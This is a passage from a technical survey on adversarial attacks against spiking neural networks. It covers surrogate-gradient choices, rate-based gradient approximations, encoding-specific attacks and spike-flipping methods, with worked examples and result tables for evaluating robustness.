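With the squared-error loss, a single FGSM step would have left 87% of the MNIST digits unchanged. An evaluator who recorded only the attack's success rate could easily have mistaken this for robustness.

Liang and colleagues restarted such attacks by flipping some input spikes at random, but this often failed on the networks trained with cross-entropy. They describe a "trap" region in which the output neurons stop responding to changes in the input, and suspect that it comes from too many spikes in the last layer before the output. Adjusting that layer's firing threshold during the attack helped.

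A wider surrogate lets the gradient pass through more neurons, but the attack cannot switch some of them on or off. Including these neurons can reverse the direction in which FGSM changes a pixel. Suppose a pixel feeds two neurons, and an extra spike from either would raise the loss. The first has a potential of 0.95 and a weight of 0.3, and the second has a potential of 0.70 and a weight of −0.5. The attacker may change the pixel by 0.2.

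| Width of the rectangle | Gradient | Change to the pixel | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | brighter by 0.2 | first neuron reaches 1.01 and fires |
| 1 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | darker by 0.2 | second neuron reaches only 0.80, and neither fires |

The narrow surrogate excludes both neurons. The wide one includes both, so the larger weight determines the direction of the perturbation, but the second neuron is too far from its threshold for a change of this size to make it fire. Only the middle width produces a successful attack.

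The exact gradient is almost always zero, so it can't guide an attack. A useful gradient should reflect whether the finite shift in potential caused by an attack would make a neuron start or stop firing. This suggests that the surrogate gradient should be roughly as wide as the shift the attack can cause, which differs between neurons, layers and inputs.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each input gradient, so multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant makes no difference. Narrowing a rectangular surrogate makes it taller, and its height multiplies the gradient again in every layer, but this doesn't change the signs as long as the values stay within floating-point range. The signs do depend on how much weight the surrogate gives to one neuron relative to another.

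### How much the surrogate matters

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, compared seven surrogates by changing only the surrogate in each network's backward pass and leaving the forward pass unchanged. They attacked correctly classified images with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. The table shows the attack's success rates on three undefended networks. VGG-16 and ResNet are standard network layouts, and the first VGG-16 took its initial weights from a conventional network. The budget is 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.0062 on ImageNet.

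| Surrogate | VGG-16 from conventional weights, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 trained with spikes, CIFAR-10 | Spiking ResNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 96.9% | 95.4% | 79.7% |
| Gaussian | 96.8% | 92.3% | 69.9% |
| Piecewise linear | 96.3% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| Rectangle | 94.2% | 76.1% | 43.8% |
| Fast sigmoid | 84.7% | 25.9% | 67.4% |
| Sigmoid | 34.6% | 80.6% | 61.2% |
| Piecewise exponential | 12.1% | 32.5% | 81.2% |

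On the first network, changing only the surrogate made the attack succeed on 97% of the images with one surrogate and 12% with another. The ranking of surrogates also changes between networks. The piecewise exponential was the worst on the first network and the best on ImageNet. The arctangent did well on all three networks, so it is a sensible default, but an evaluator who tries only one surrogate may badly underestimate the attack. Defended networks can be just as sensitive to the surrogate, and on one of them success ranged from 31.3% to 98.5%. Xu and colleagues warn that this can produce gradient masking, where a network appears robust only because the attacker computed a poor gradient.

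Part of the difference between these surrogates may come from their width rather than their shape. The arctangent surrogate in this comparison is 1/(1 + π²d²), where d is the distance from the threshold. It falls from 1 at the threshold to 0.19 at a distance of 0.65, which is how far the example neuron is from firing at step two of input B. The sigmoid surrogate falls only from 0.25 to 0.225 over the same distance, so a neuron that far from the threshold gets almost the same surrogate gradient as one about to fire.

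Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, kept the surrogate's arctangent shape and varied only its sharpness, α. A larger α makes the curve narrower and taller. The attack's success rate rose with α and then fell. This matches the two-neuron example, where the widest surrogate misled the attack and the narrowest gave no gradient.

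### The surrogate from training may be unknown and is not always best

A white-box attacker has the network's structure, weights and thresholds, but not necessarily the surrogate used to train it. Running the network doesn't require the surrogate, so a developer can distribute the finished model without it. Lun and colleagues call such surrogates invisible. Two networks trained with different surrogates could even end up with the same weights, and the finished models would then be indistinguishable.

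Keeping the surrogate secret offers little protection, since the attacker can try several on each input and keep any attack that works. The forward pass is exact, so a misclassification is real no matter how the attacker found the perturbation. An evaluator can also try several surrogates and count an input as broken if an attack using any of them succeeds.

An attacker who knows the training surrogate still has to choose one for the attack. Lun and colleagues point out that the training surrogate is meant to improve the weights, while an attack needs the loss gradient with respect to the input. Training also seems to tolerate a poor surrogate better. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which surrogates of different shapes trained networks about equally well. This is probably because training averages over many inputs and can correct early mistakes later, while FGSM has one input and takes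 one step.

Lun and colleagues tested FGSM on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 52.4% of images with the training surrogate and 79.6% with their own surrogate, which they applied without knowing the training one. With PGD, the rates were 99.8% and 100%, respectively, because repeated steps can make up for a poor gradient on an undefended network.

Some local learning rules also compute training gradients by sending errors backwards through random matrices instead of the network's own weights. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that these matrices contribute to the apparent robustness of networks trained this way. FGSM reduced accuracy more when it also used adversarial inputs transferred from another network.

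### Replacing spike times with firing rates

An attacker can avoid differentiating individual spikes by working with each neuron's firing rate, its number of spikes divided by the number of time steps. This makes sense only if the rates carry most of the information. Bu, Ding and colleagues tested this in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) by shuffling the order of every neuron's output spikes. Accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.2% for a CIFAR-10 network with a leak factor of 0.5, and from 77.0% to 75.4% for a CIFAR10-DVS network. These networks therefore made little use of timing, unlike the networks trained on equal-count spoken digits.

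Their rate gradient approximation (RGA) replaces the whole time series of each neuron by two averages, its input current I and its firing rate r. If neuron j feeds neuron i, the gradient passes back as

∂L/∂rⱼ = ∂L/∂rᵢ · ∂rᵢ/∂Iᵢ · wᵢⱼ

Only the middle factor is unknown. To estimate it, Bu and colleagues calculated how often a neuron fires under a constant current. The potential after t steps is I · (1 − τᵗ)/(1 − τ), and setting this equal to the threshold gives the time to the first spike. For a current of 0.56, which the example neuron receives from a directly encoded pixel of 0.8, that time is 3.2 steps. The neuron therefore first fires at step four and then every four steps, a rate of 1/4.

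This relation between current and rate still has no usable derivative. Below a current of (1 − τ)V, the neuron never fires, and above V, it fires at every step. In between, the rate goes up in jumps, and a smoothed version of the curve would have an infinite slope at the point where firing begins. Bu and colleagues therefore use two straight lines:

∂r/∂I = γ, for 0 ≤ I ≤ (1 − τ)V

∂r/∂I = [1 − γV(1 − τ)] / [(β + τ − 1)V], for (1 − τ)V < I ≤ βV

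∂r/∂I = 0, otherwise

The constant γ = 0.2 keeps a gradient flowing through neurons that receive too little current to fire. The constant β = 2 does the same for neurons whose current, if held constant, would make them fire at every step. In the example neuron, the slope is 0.2 up to a current of 0.5 and 0.6 from there to 2.

Inputs A and B both deliver an average current of 0.28, so both give a slope of 0.2 and a spike-count gradient of 0.14 at every time step. This avoids the zero gradient on input B, but the method cannot distinguish the two inputs, even though only A makes the neuron fire. Because the gradient is the same at every step, an attacker also cannot use it to choose when to add a spike. This matters little for a directly encoded photograph, where one pixel value applies to every step, but it is a serious limitation for an attack on spike timing.

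On a VGG-11 network with a leak factor of 0.9, RGA raised the success rate of FGSM from 89.9% to 94.4%. On a ResNet-17, the gain was larger, from 84.2% to 92.9%. With PGD, attacks using either gradient succeeded on nearly every image. Bu and colleagues also found that running the network for more time steps while computing the gradient improved RGA, since a longer run gives a better estimate of the rates. The extra steps did not help the attack that used the training surrogate.

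### Combining rates with individual potentials

Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks Through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, objected that the average current doesn't determine the firing rate, which also depends on when the input spikes arrive. For example, inputs A and B produce the same average current but firing rates of 1/5 and 0.

Their attack, HART, keeps each potential in the calculation but simplifies how gradients travel through time. It removes the leak and reset paths from the backward pass, and averages what remains over all T time steps:

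ḡ = (1/T) · Σₜ g(u[t] − V) · ∂L/∂s[t]

Every input of the neuron then receives the gradient w · ḡ at every time step. Hao and colleagues remove the leak and reset because they link gradients across time steps, making the rate's effect harder to isolate. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the result on average equals a rate-based gradient. The loss depends only on average rates, so ∂L/∂s[t] is the same at every step, and an attacker can therefore sum g during the forward pass.

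The attacker can adjust the width of g to control how much the individual potentials matter. With a rectangle of width 0.5 in the example neuron, inputs A and B each have one potential in the window, so both give a gradient of 2/5 × 0.7 = 0.28 at every step. With a width of 0.2, A gives 5/5 × 0.7 = 0.7 and B gives zero. So HART can distinguish the two inputs where RGA cannot, but it still gives all time steps on one line the same gradient.

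Hao and colleagues argue that networks retain more temporal information when they leak more or run for fewer steps. As evidence, they attacked CIFAR10-DVS networks using a gradient based only on firing rates. With ten time steps, PGD succeeded on 89.6% of inputs for a network without a leak and 58.0% for one with a leak factor of 0.5. This fits their argument, though the leaky network may also have been harder to attack for other reasons. The shuffling test measured something different, since a network can classify well from rates alone and still have firing patterns that affect its gradient.

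### Matching the surrogate to the spread of potentials

RGA and HART use a surrogate whose shape doesn't adapt to the network under attack. Lun and colleagues instead set its width from the potentials that occur when the network runs. Their potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) starts from a simple experiment: move a neuron's potential up and down by a random amount, and see whether its output changes. Let h be the firing step, δ the scale of the movement, and z a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimated slope is the average over z of

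z · [h(u + zδ − V) − h(u − zδ − V)] / (2δ)

The two values of h differ only if the movement is larger than the distance to the threshold. Averaging over all z therefore gives more weight to neurons that a typical movement could switch on or off. Lun and colleagues set δ to σ, the standard deviation of the potentials, and the average becomes a bell curve:

g(u − V) = 1/(√(2π) · σ) · exp(−(u − V)² / (2σ²))

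The more widely the potentials are spread, the wider the curve. The derivation assumes that the potentials are normally distributed and that the attack doesn't change this distribution much. It is also most accurate for potentials near the average, but the attack depends mainly on neurons whose potentials are near the threshold.

Neurons fire much less than half the time, so most potentials near the threshold lie below it. The attack would then mostly make silent neurons fire and seldom silence active ones. Lun and colleagues correct for this by shifting the centre of the surrogate curve up by 0.5σ. With σ = 0.25, the surrogate for the silent neuron at 0.875 drops from 1.41 to 0.97, while that for the firing neuron at 1.05 drops only from 1.56 to 1.53.

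### Adapting the sharpness for each neuron and input

Wang and colleagues object that PDSG takes its width from a batch of inputs and cannot adapt to a single one. Their adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) gives every neuron a separate sharpness α for each time step and each input, and updates it during the attack. To choose α, they first define how far the gradient has vanished at a distance x from the threshold:

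G(x) = ∫ g(t) dt, from −x to x

The surrogate has a total area of 1, and G(x) is the share of that area closer to the threshold than x. It is 0 for a neuron exactly at the threshold and approaches 1 for a neuron so far away that almost no gradient is left. A sharper surrogate makes G rise faster. For the exact derivative of the firing step, G is 1 at every distance above zero. Wang and colleagues use the arctangent surrogate, for which the integral has a simple form:

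g(x) = α / (2 · [1 + (παx/2)²])

G(x) = (2/π) · arctan(παx/2)

The aim is to make the surrogate as sharp as possible while keeping the average of G below a chosen limit A. A neuron's distance |u − V| changes as the attack alters the input, so the average has to cover all those distances. Here it helps that g falls with distance, so each further stretch adds less area than the one before, and the curve of G bends downwards. For such a curve, Jensen's inequality says that the average of G is at most the value of G at the average distance:

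E[G(|u − V|)] ≤ G(E|u − V|)

It is therefore enough to set the right-hand side equal to A. This gives arctan(πα · E|u − V|/2) = πA/2, and solving for α gives

α = 2/(π · E|u − V|) · tan(πA/2)

With A = 0.87 and an average distance of 0.5, the tangent is 4.83 and α is about 6.1. If the average distance is only 0.1, α rises to about 31. The surrogate is therefore narrow for neurons that stay close to their threshold and wide enough to pass some gradient for those that stay far from it. Wang and colleagues measured G across a network with A = 0.87 and found that the values clustered around 0.867, whereas they were much more spread out with a fixed sharpness. ASSG also achieved a higher success rate than the best fixed α.

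The attacker doesn't know the average distance in advance, so ASSG estimates it as the attack proceeds. At each iteration, the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current distance. ASSG also tracks how much the distance varies and slightly widens the surrogate for neurons whose distance varies a lot.

This makes the method poorly suited to FGSM. The estimate starts at 1 for every neuron, so after one iteration with these settings, α is about 3.0 whether the neuron's distance is 0.1 or 0.5, and a single-step attack would in effect use a fixed arctangent surrogate. Even after ten iterations, the starting value still makes up 35% of the estimate. An attacker could instead measure the distances in a few forward passes before taking the step.

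### Conflicting comparisons

Each of these surrogates did best, or close to it, in its designers' own tests, but the results don't agree across groups. Both columns below show FGSM's success rate at a budget of 8/255 on an undefended, directly encoded VGG-11 for CIFAR-10.

| Surrogate | Tests by Hao and colleagues | Tests by Lun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| From training | 89.9% | 45.4% |
| RGA | 94.4% | 37.0% |
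| HART | 97.2% | 38.9% |
| PDSG | not tested | 82.7% |

RGA and HART did better than the training surrogate in one set of tests and worse in the other. The networks had the same layout but came from different training runs, and the training surrogate was twice as successful in one set as in the other. PDSG isn't always the most successful either. With PGD at a smaller budget of 2/255, against the same network of Lun and colleagues, HART succeeded on 48.1% of the images and PDSG on 39.2%.

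The rate approximation failed almost completely when Lun and colleagues attacked a spiking transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from different parts of the image. On ImageNet, PGD with RGA succeeded on 2.8% of images, compared with 99.9% with the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues found HART much weaker on a type of neuron that has no reset and mixes all time steps together, which violates the assumptions used to derive HART.

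The number of iterations may explain some of the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues ran 100 iterations against adversarially trained networks, RGA and PDSG mostly did worse than the training surrogate, while ASSG did best in most settings. They point out that earlier comparisons used at most ten iterations of PGD, so a surrogate could do best by raising the loss quickly early on, even if it later stalled. Their comparison somewhat favours ASSG, because they report the best result from several values of A for each network.

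The adaptive method, ASSG, also needs more time and memory. In the reported measurements, one training epoch on CIFAR-10 took 15.4 seconds and 13.6 gigabytes with ASSG, 11.3 seconds and 9.5 gigabytes with the training surrogate, and 8.0 seconds and 8.2 gigabytes with RGA. In the same computing time, an evaluator could therefore run nearly two RGA attacks for each ASSG attack, or try several fixed surrogates on the inputs the first one failed to break.

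## Attacking an image before it is encoded as spikes

An attacker who changes an image before it is encoded as spikes has to combine the gradients from all the time steps into one value per pixel. How to combine them depends on the encoder.

### Direct encoding

Direct encoding feeds the same value x at every step, so the chain rule gives the pixel gradient as a sum:

∂L/∂x = Σₜ ∂L/∂x[t]

A pixel of 0.70 defeated plain FGSM earlier, because the example neuron never fires and its exact gradient is zero. With a rectangular surrogate of width 0.5, the gradient of the spike count looks like this:

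| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0.49 | 0.735 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.949 | |
| Gradient | 0.28 | 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.15 |

The sum is positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 brightens the pixel to 0.80, and the neuron fires at step four. Apart from the surrogate, this is ordinary image FGSM, and PGD can be adapted in the same way. But the attacker must add the gradients before taking the sign. Gradients of 0.9, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2 add up to 0.1, so the pixel should get brighter even though four of the five gradients are negative.

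Undefended spiking networks with direct encoding hardly resist such attacks. In *RSC-SNN*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ran seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 against a small spiking network on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell from 90.69% to 0.03%. The accuracy of a conventional network with the same layout fell from 90.95% to 0.12%.

### Getting a gradient past the random draw

In the earlier example of rate encoding, five random draws turned a pixel of 0.8 into 1 0 1 1 1. The same draws would produce the same spikes for any pixel between 0.64 and 0.92, the two draws closest to 0.8. A small change in brightness doesn't change the spikes, so the gradient through the encoder is zero.

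The average of many draws equals x, so its slope with respect to x is 1. An attacker can therefore run the encoder normally in the forward pass and treat its output as x in the backward pass. This method is called the straight-through estimator. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2024) uses it for its attacks. The pixel gradient is again the sum over time steps, but the potentials now come from a random spike train.

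The attack must account for the encoder. When Mukhoty and colleagues attacked a rate-encoded CIFAR-10 network with an FGSM that assumed direct encoding, accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 75.6%. The straight-through version reduced accuracy to 43.7%.

Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) had earlier described a similar method in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*. They run the network on the random spikes, use a surrogate to carry the loss gradient back to the first layer's potentials, and add up the gradients from all time steps. They then treat the first layer as if it had received each pixel's average spike rate instead of separate spikes, so its potentials depend on the image only through the layer's weights. In a convolutional layer, each pixel reaches several neurons through different weights of a small sliding filter. Convolving the summed gradient with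 the same filter, rotated by 180 degrees, adds up the contributions from all those neurons. The sign of the result gives the FGSM step.

This last operation is linear, so the attacker can sum over the time steps before or after it and get the same result, which makes the method nearly the same as the straight-through sum. The average-rate assumption suited the networks that Sharmin and colleagues attacked, which ran for 100 or 200 steps and whose neurons lost only 1% of their potential per step. It is cruder for a network that runs for four steps and whose neurons lose half their potential per step.

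Liang and colleagues sample a new spike encoding of the image at every iteration. They convert the gradient at each time step to −1, 0 or +1, using a random rule that favours large gradients. They then average over the time steps, add the result to the image and clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. With five time steps, a nonzero value at a single time step changes a pixel by 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, unless the attacker scales the step down. They allow changes this large because they limit the average change over the whole image, not the largest change to any single pixel, so their success rates for images are not comparable with those of attacks that limit each pixel's change to 8/255.

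### Averaging over repeated encodings

A single random encoding may give a useless gradient. Suppose the example neuron receives a rate-encoded pixel of 0.8 for only two steps. It fires only if a spike arrives at both, which happens with probability x², or 64%. The true slope of that probability is 2x = 1.6, so brightening the pixel makes the neuron more likely to fire. With the surrogate of width 0.5, the straight-through gradient is 2.1 when the train is 1 1 and zero for the other three trains, so an attacker who draws a single encoding gets a zero gradient 36% of the time.

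Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by encoding the same image m times, computing a gradient for each encoding, and averaging the gradients before taking the sign. With ten encodings, the chance that all the gradients are zero drops to about 1 in 27,000. The average tends towards 0.64 × 2.1 = 1.34, which is still below 1.6. Averaging removes the randomness but not the surrogate's error. The surrogate still leaves out the effect of a second spike on the train 1 0, which would also make the neuron fire.

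Wang and colleagues used EOT to compare gradient methods on adversarially trained networks with Poisson encoding and four time steps. Each attack ran for 50 iterations with ten encodings per iteration, so it needed 500 backward passes. The table shows success rates with a perturbation bound of 8/255 for SA-PGD, their variant of PGD with momentum and adaptive step sizes. Attacks on networks with direct encoding ran for 100 iterations and needed no averaging.

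| Gradient | CIFAR-10, Poisson | CIFAR-10, direct | CIFAR-100, Poisson | CIFAR-100, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From training | 60.6% | 75.1% | 80.7% | 88.3% |
| RGA | 59.4% | 65.1% | 77.5% | 83.1% |
| PDSG | 57.1% | 68.8% | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| HART | 63.6% | 79.5% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ASSG | 62.8% | 88.4% | 81.0% | 93.2% |

ASSG, which adapts the surrogate's sharpness to each neuron, leads by nine points on CIFAR-10 with direct encoding but is slightly behind HART with Poisson encoding. HART kept this lead when Wang and colleagues used Auto-PGD (61.9% against 60.7%).

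The settings may explain why ASSG loses its advantage. ASSG relies on an estimate of each neuron's usual distance from the threshold, and random encoding makes that distance fluctuate. Wang and colleagues therefore slowed the updates, keeping 99% of the old estimate at each iteration instead of 90%. After 50 iterations, the arbitrary starting value still makes up about 61% of the estimate (0.99⁵⁰), so ASSG had only partly adapted. HART gives every time step on a line the same gradient, which probably does little to weaken the attack here, because the exact timing of a Poisson spike carries no information about the image.

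### Protection or a noisier gradient?

In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the Poisson network had lower clean accuracy than the directly encoded one (71.8% against 78.7%), but it still classified about 26% of all images correctly under the strongest attack, compared with 9% for the directly encoded network. The Poisson noise might make the network less sensitive to small changes, or it might only make the attack's gradient worse. A better attack would remove the benefit only in the second case.

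Wu and colleagues argue that random encoding gives real protection. They compare Poisson encoding to randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to copies of the input and picks the class the network predicts most often across them. In both cases the noisy input equals the original image on average. Their encoder adds Gaussian noise to the image, and they tested it with and without EOT. On CIFAR-10, EOT lowered accuracy under attack from 37.3% to 28.7% at the weaker noise setting and from 58.9% to 48.9% at the stronger one. About nine or ten points of the apparent robustness were therefore due to a noisy gradient. The rest remained under this attack, though a longer one might reduce it.

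Their results for Poisson encoding, again with seven steps of PGD, also depend heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Direct, clean | Direct, attacked | Poisson, clean | Poisson, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 0.03% | 83.2% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.5% | 0.22% | 58.5% | 15.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.9% | 0.01% | 48.1% | 2.7% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-19) | 56.4% | 0.02% | 40.2% | 2.7% |

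On ImageNet, Poisson encoding costs 16 points of clean accuracy and saves fewer than three under attack.

The encoding noise on a single pixel is much larger than the attack. Over four time steps, the average spike rate of a pixel with intensity 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.2, more than six times the attack budget of 8/255. But the noise is independent between pixels and partly cancels, while the attacker pushes every pixel in a harmful direction. In a linear model with 784 such pixels and weights of size 0.1, the attack shifts the output by 2.46, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.56. Noise of this size can keep the attacker from finding the right direction, but it does little to stop the attack once the attacker has found it.

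Sharmin and colleagues found evidence suggesting that spiking gradients are less effective for crafting attacks. They computed FGSM attacks on one network and tested them on a separately trained spiking network. Attacks from another spiking network left it with 32.9% accuracy, while attacks from a conventional network left it with 21.5%. Their white-box results were mixed. Under PGD, the spiking network was more accurate than the conventional one on CIFAR-10 with one architecture (3.8% versus 1.8%), but less accurate on CIFAR-100 (6.3% versus 8.5%).

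Mukhoty and colleagues also proved a guarantee in 2024, though a very small one. With one time step, the most probable class can't change if the changes to all pixels add up to less than (p_a − p_b)/2, where p_a and p_b are the average probabilities that the network assigns to the top two classes over all random encodings. The proof uses the fact that the slope of a class probability with respect to a pixel is the difference between two probabilities, one with a spike and one without, so it can't exceed 1. For T steps, they divide the limit by T · 3^(T−1), which is 108 at T = 4. Even a completely certain network is then guaranteed to withstand only changes totaling less than 0.5/108, or about one brightness level in one pixel.

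That divisor is larger than necessary. The T draws are independent, so the one-step argument applies to each separately, and adding the slopes gives a divisor of T. With that divisor, the guarantee at T = 4 covers a total change of about 32 brightness levels, but an FGSM attack at 8/255 can change a CIFAR-10 image by up to 24,576. The theorem therefore can't account for the robustness measured in these experiments.

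### Signed spikes and sparse encoding attacks

Rate encoding is noisiest for pixels of medium brightness, since two independent draws for a pixel of brightness x differ with probability 2x(1 − x). Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025) reduce this noise in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* by subtracting the dataset's mean brightness before encoding. Negative values then produce spikes of −1. If the mean is 0.4, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.1, and the probability that two draws differ falls from 0.5 to 0.18. A pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.4 and gets noisier, so the benefit depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, two encodings of an image at one time step are expected to differ in 942 of 3,072 values, down from 994 without the subtraction.

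Their second proposal, the sparse encoding attack (SEA), changes the spikes themselves, after the random encoding has been done. It can change at most k spikes per time step. Adding a spike helps only where the gradient is positive and there is no spike yet, and deleting one helps only where the gradient is negative and a spike is present. Of these useful changes, SEA makes the k with the largest gradient magnitudes. For example, with gradients 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2 on three lines that hold 1, 1 and 0, the first line already has a spike, so SEA with k = 1 deletes the second. If the loss were exactly linear, no other choice of k changes would raise it more. With signed spikes, changing −1 to 1 counts as one change but has twice the effect of adding or deleting a spike.

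The table shows the accuracy of normally trained CIFAR-10 networks with four time steps.

| Attack | Rate encoding | Signed rate encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 82.1% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 44.8% | 44.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 38.9% | 36.9% |
| SEA, k = 10 | 44.3% | 39.6% |
| SEA, k = 20 | 28.7% | 29.1% |

Signed encoding raises clean accuracy by three points and lowers accuracy under PGD by two, as expected if the noise had provided some of the robustness. Running the original encoding for ten steps instead of four has a similar effect, raising clean accuracy to 84.2% and lowering accuracy under PGD to 30.7%. This fits both explanations of the robustness, because less noise also gives the attacker a cleaner gradient.

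Mukhoty and colleagues treat k = 10 as equivalent to a pixel budget of 8/255, because an attack of that size changes the expected number of differences between two encodings by about ten. But brightening a dark pixel raises that number and brightening a bright one lowers it, so the effects cancel. If the encoder uses the same random draws before and after the attack, changing every pixel by 8/255 flips about 96 of the 3,072 values at each step. SEA therefore does as much damage as FGSM with about a tenth of the flips. However, SEA has the advantage of using the actual spikes that the network will receive, while FGSM must change the image before the encoder draws them.

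A fixed k also has less effect on larger images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.6% under SEA with k = 20 and 22.5% under FGSM, because 20 changes are very few among 150,528 values.

After adversarial training with SEA, networks were suspiciously more accurate under the attack than on clean images. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a network with signed encoding scored 84.0% on clean images and 92.3% under SEA with k = 10. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.2%. SEA uses the correct label to choose its changes, so the network may have learned to infer the label from them. PGD on the pixels reduced the same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 51.9%, which is a better indication of its robustness.

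### Latency encoding turns brightness into timing

Under the linear latency rule, a pixel with brightness x spikes at t = T(1 − x), so changing its brightness by δ moves its spike by −Tδ. With T = 100, a change of 8/255 moves the spike by 3.1 steps, which becomes three or occasionally four steps when spike times are rounded to whole steps. With T = 10, the same change moves the spike by 0.3 of a step, and rounding either removes the shift or enlarges it to a whole step.

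| Pixel, T = 10 | Exact time | Rounded | Time after brightening by 8/255 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.69 | 2 |
| 0.84 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.29 | 1 |

The first pixel's spike stays where it was, while the second pixel's spike moves a full step. A full step normally corresponds to a difference of 25.5 brightness levels, but the second pixel was only about three levels from the boundary at 0.85. If brightness values are evenly spread, an FGSM step at this budget moves about 31% of the spikes and leaves the other 69% in place. The attacker could restore the pixels behind those unmoved spikes to their original values without changing the network's input.

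Unlike a rate encoder, this encoder makes no random draws, so the attacker knows exactly which spikes each image will produce. With T = 10 time steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attacker can shift the spikes of about 63% of pixels, each by one step and in only one direction. The other spikes can't be shifted, so the attacker only has to choose which of the movable ones to shift.

The gradient follows from the chain rule if the attacker ignores the rounding in the backward pass:

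∂L/∂x = −T · ∂L/∂t

FGSM darkens a pixel to delay its spike if a later spike would raise the loss. Some networks compute directly with first-spike times, so the attacker can compute ∂L/∂t, the derivative of the loss with respect to spike time. With discrete time steps, the attacker can estimate this derivative by subtracting the gradient at the spike's current step from the gradient at the next step.

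For example, suppose two pixels feed the example neuron, and their spikes at steps one and three together form input B, 1 0 1 0 0. The gradients at the first three steps were 0.35, 0.7 and 1.4. Delaying the first pixel's spike by one step should raise the spike count by 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, so the attacker darkens that pixel. The estimate has the right sign, because the neuron fires once the two spikes arrive in neighbouring steps. Moving the second pixel's spike one step earlier would also make the neuron fire, but the estimated change is 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7. Each gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in spike height, so the difference between two gradients can have the wrong sign when a whole spike moves.

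An early comparison, *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2018), found latency-type encoding significantly less resilient than rate encoding in networks with 16 time steps. However, its attacks altered the spikes directly. The result may not hold for an attacker who can change only the image, because a pixel budget of 8/255 would have moved a spike by only half a time step at that resolution.

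## Adding and deleting spikes in binary inputs

A small FGSM step on a binary grid produces fractional spikes, and rounding removes the change, as with input B earlier. The same happens if the attacker tries to silence the example neuron on input A, 1 1 0 0 0. The loss then rises as the spike count falls, so its gradient is −0.7, −1.4, 0, 0, 0. A step of 0.1 gives 0.9 0.9 0 0 0, which would silence the neuron, but rounding restores 1 1 0 0 0.

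A larger step doesn't help much, because once it exceeds 0.5, FGSM flips every bin whose gradient points towards the other value, however small the gradient. Here it deletes both spikes, although deleting either one would silence the neuron. Liang and colleagues conclude that on binary inputs the choice of bins matters more than the size of the change, which is all that FGSM controls.

### Scoring bins and flipping them

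Flipping a bin that holds x changes its value by 1 − 2x, which is +1 for an empty bin and −1 for a spike. The gradient therefore predicts that the flip will change the loss by

(1 − 2x) · ∂L/∂x

For input A, these scores are 0.7, 1.4, 0, 0 and 0, so deleting the second spike looks best. Most attacks on binary grids compute such scores, flip some bins within the budget, and repeat with a new gradient until the network makes a mistake. The sparse encoding attack on rate-encoded images uses the same scores. The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the bins and what they do when the gradient is poor.

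Early attacks did not use gradients. In 2018, Bagheri and colleagues flipped input spikes and observed how the output changed. This requires one run of the network per candidate flip, or 327,680 runs to try each bin of a 128-by-128 recording with ten time bins. Computing the gradient scores every flip in a single forward and backward pass. Most of the attacks in *DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) used fixed search patterns, but one used the gradient. When Büchel and colleagues tested that attack on gesture recordings, it succeeded 92.4% of the time but changed a median of 227,343 out of 655,360 bins, probably because it neither rounded its changes nor kept them within bounds.

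Small steps can also work if they accumulate. Büchel and colleagues tried a version of PGD that keeps a continuous copy of the input. It computes each gradient on the rounded input but adds the step to the copy. On input A, six steps of 0.1 lower both spikes in the copy to 0.4, which rounds to zero. The attack then returns to the original input and flips bins one at a time, starting with those that changed most in the copy, until the network misclassifies the input. In the example, this deletes one spike instead of two.

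This version fooled the network on only 48.6% of N-MNIST recordings and 88.3% of gestures. A variant that gives each bin a spike probability and samples from it reached 100% and 99.2%, but needed a median of 1,091 runs of the network per N-MNIST recording and 555 per gesture.

### Drawing flips at random from the gradient

Liang and colleagues built a gradient-to-spike converter, which turns the gradient into legal flips in three steps:

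1. **Sampling.** The converter scales the sizes of the gradients to the range from 0 to 1 and selects each bin with that probability.
2. **Taking signs.** Each selected gradient becomes +1 or −1, and all others become 0.
3. **Blocking overflow.** The converter cancels any +1 in a bin that already holds a spike and any −1 in an empty bin.

It then adds what remains to the input. On input A, this works as follows:

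| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
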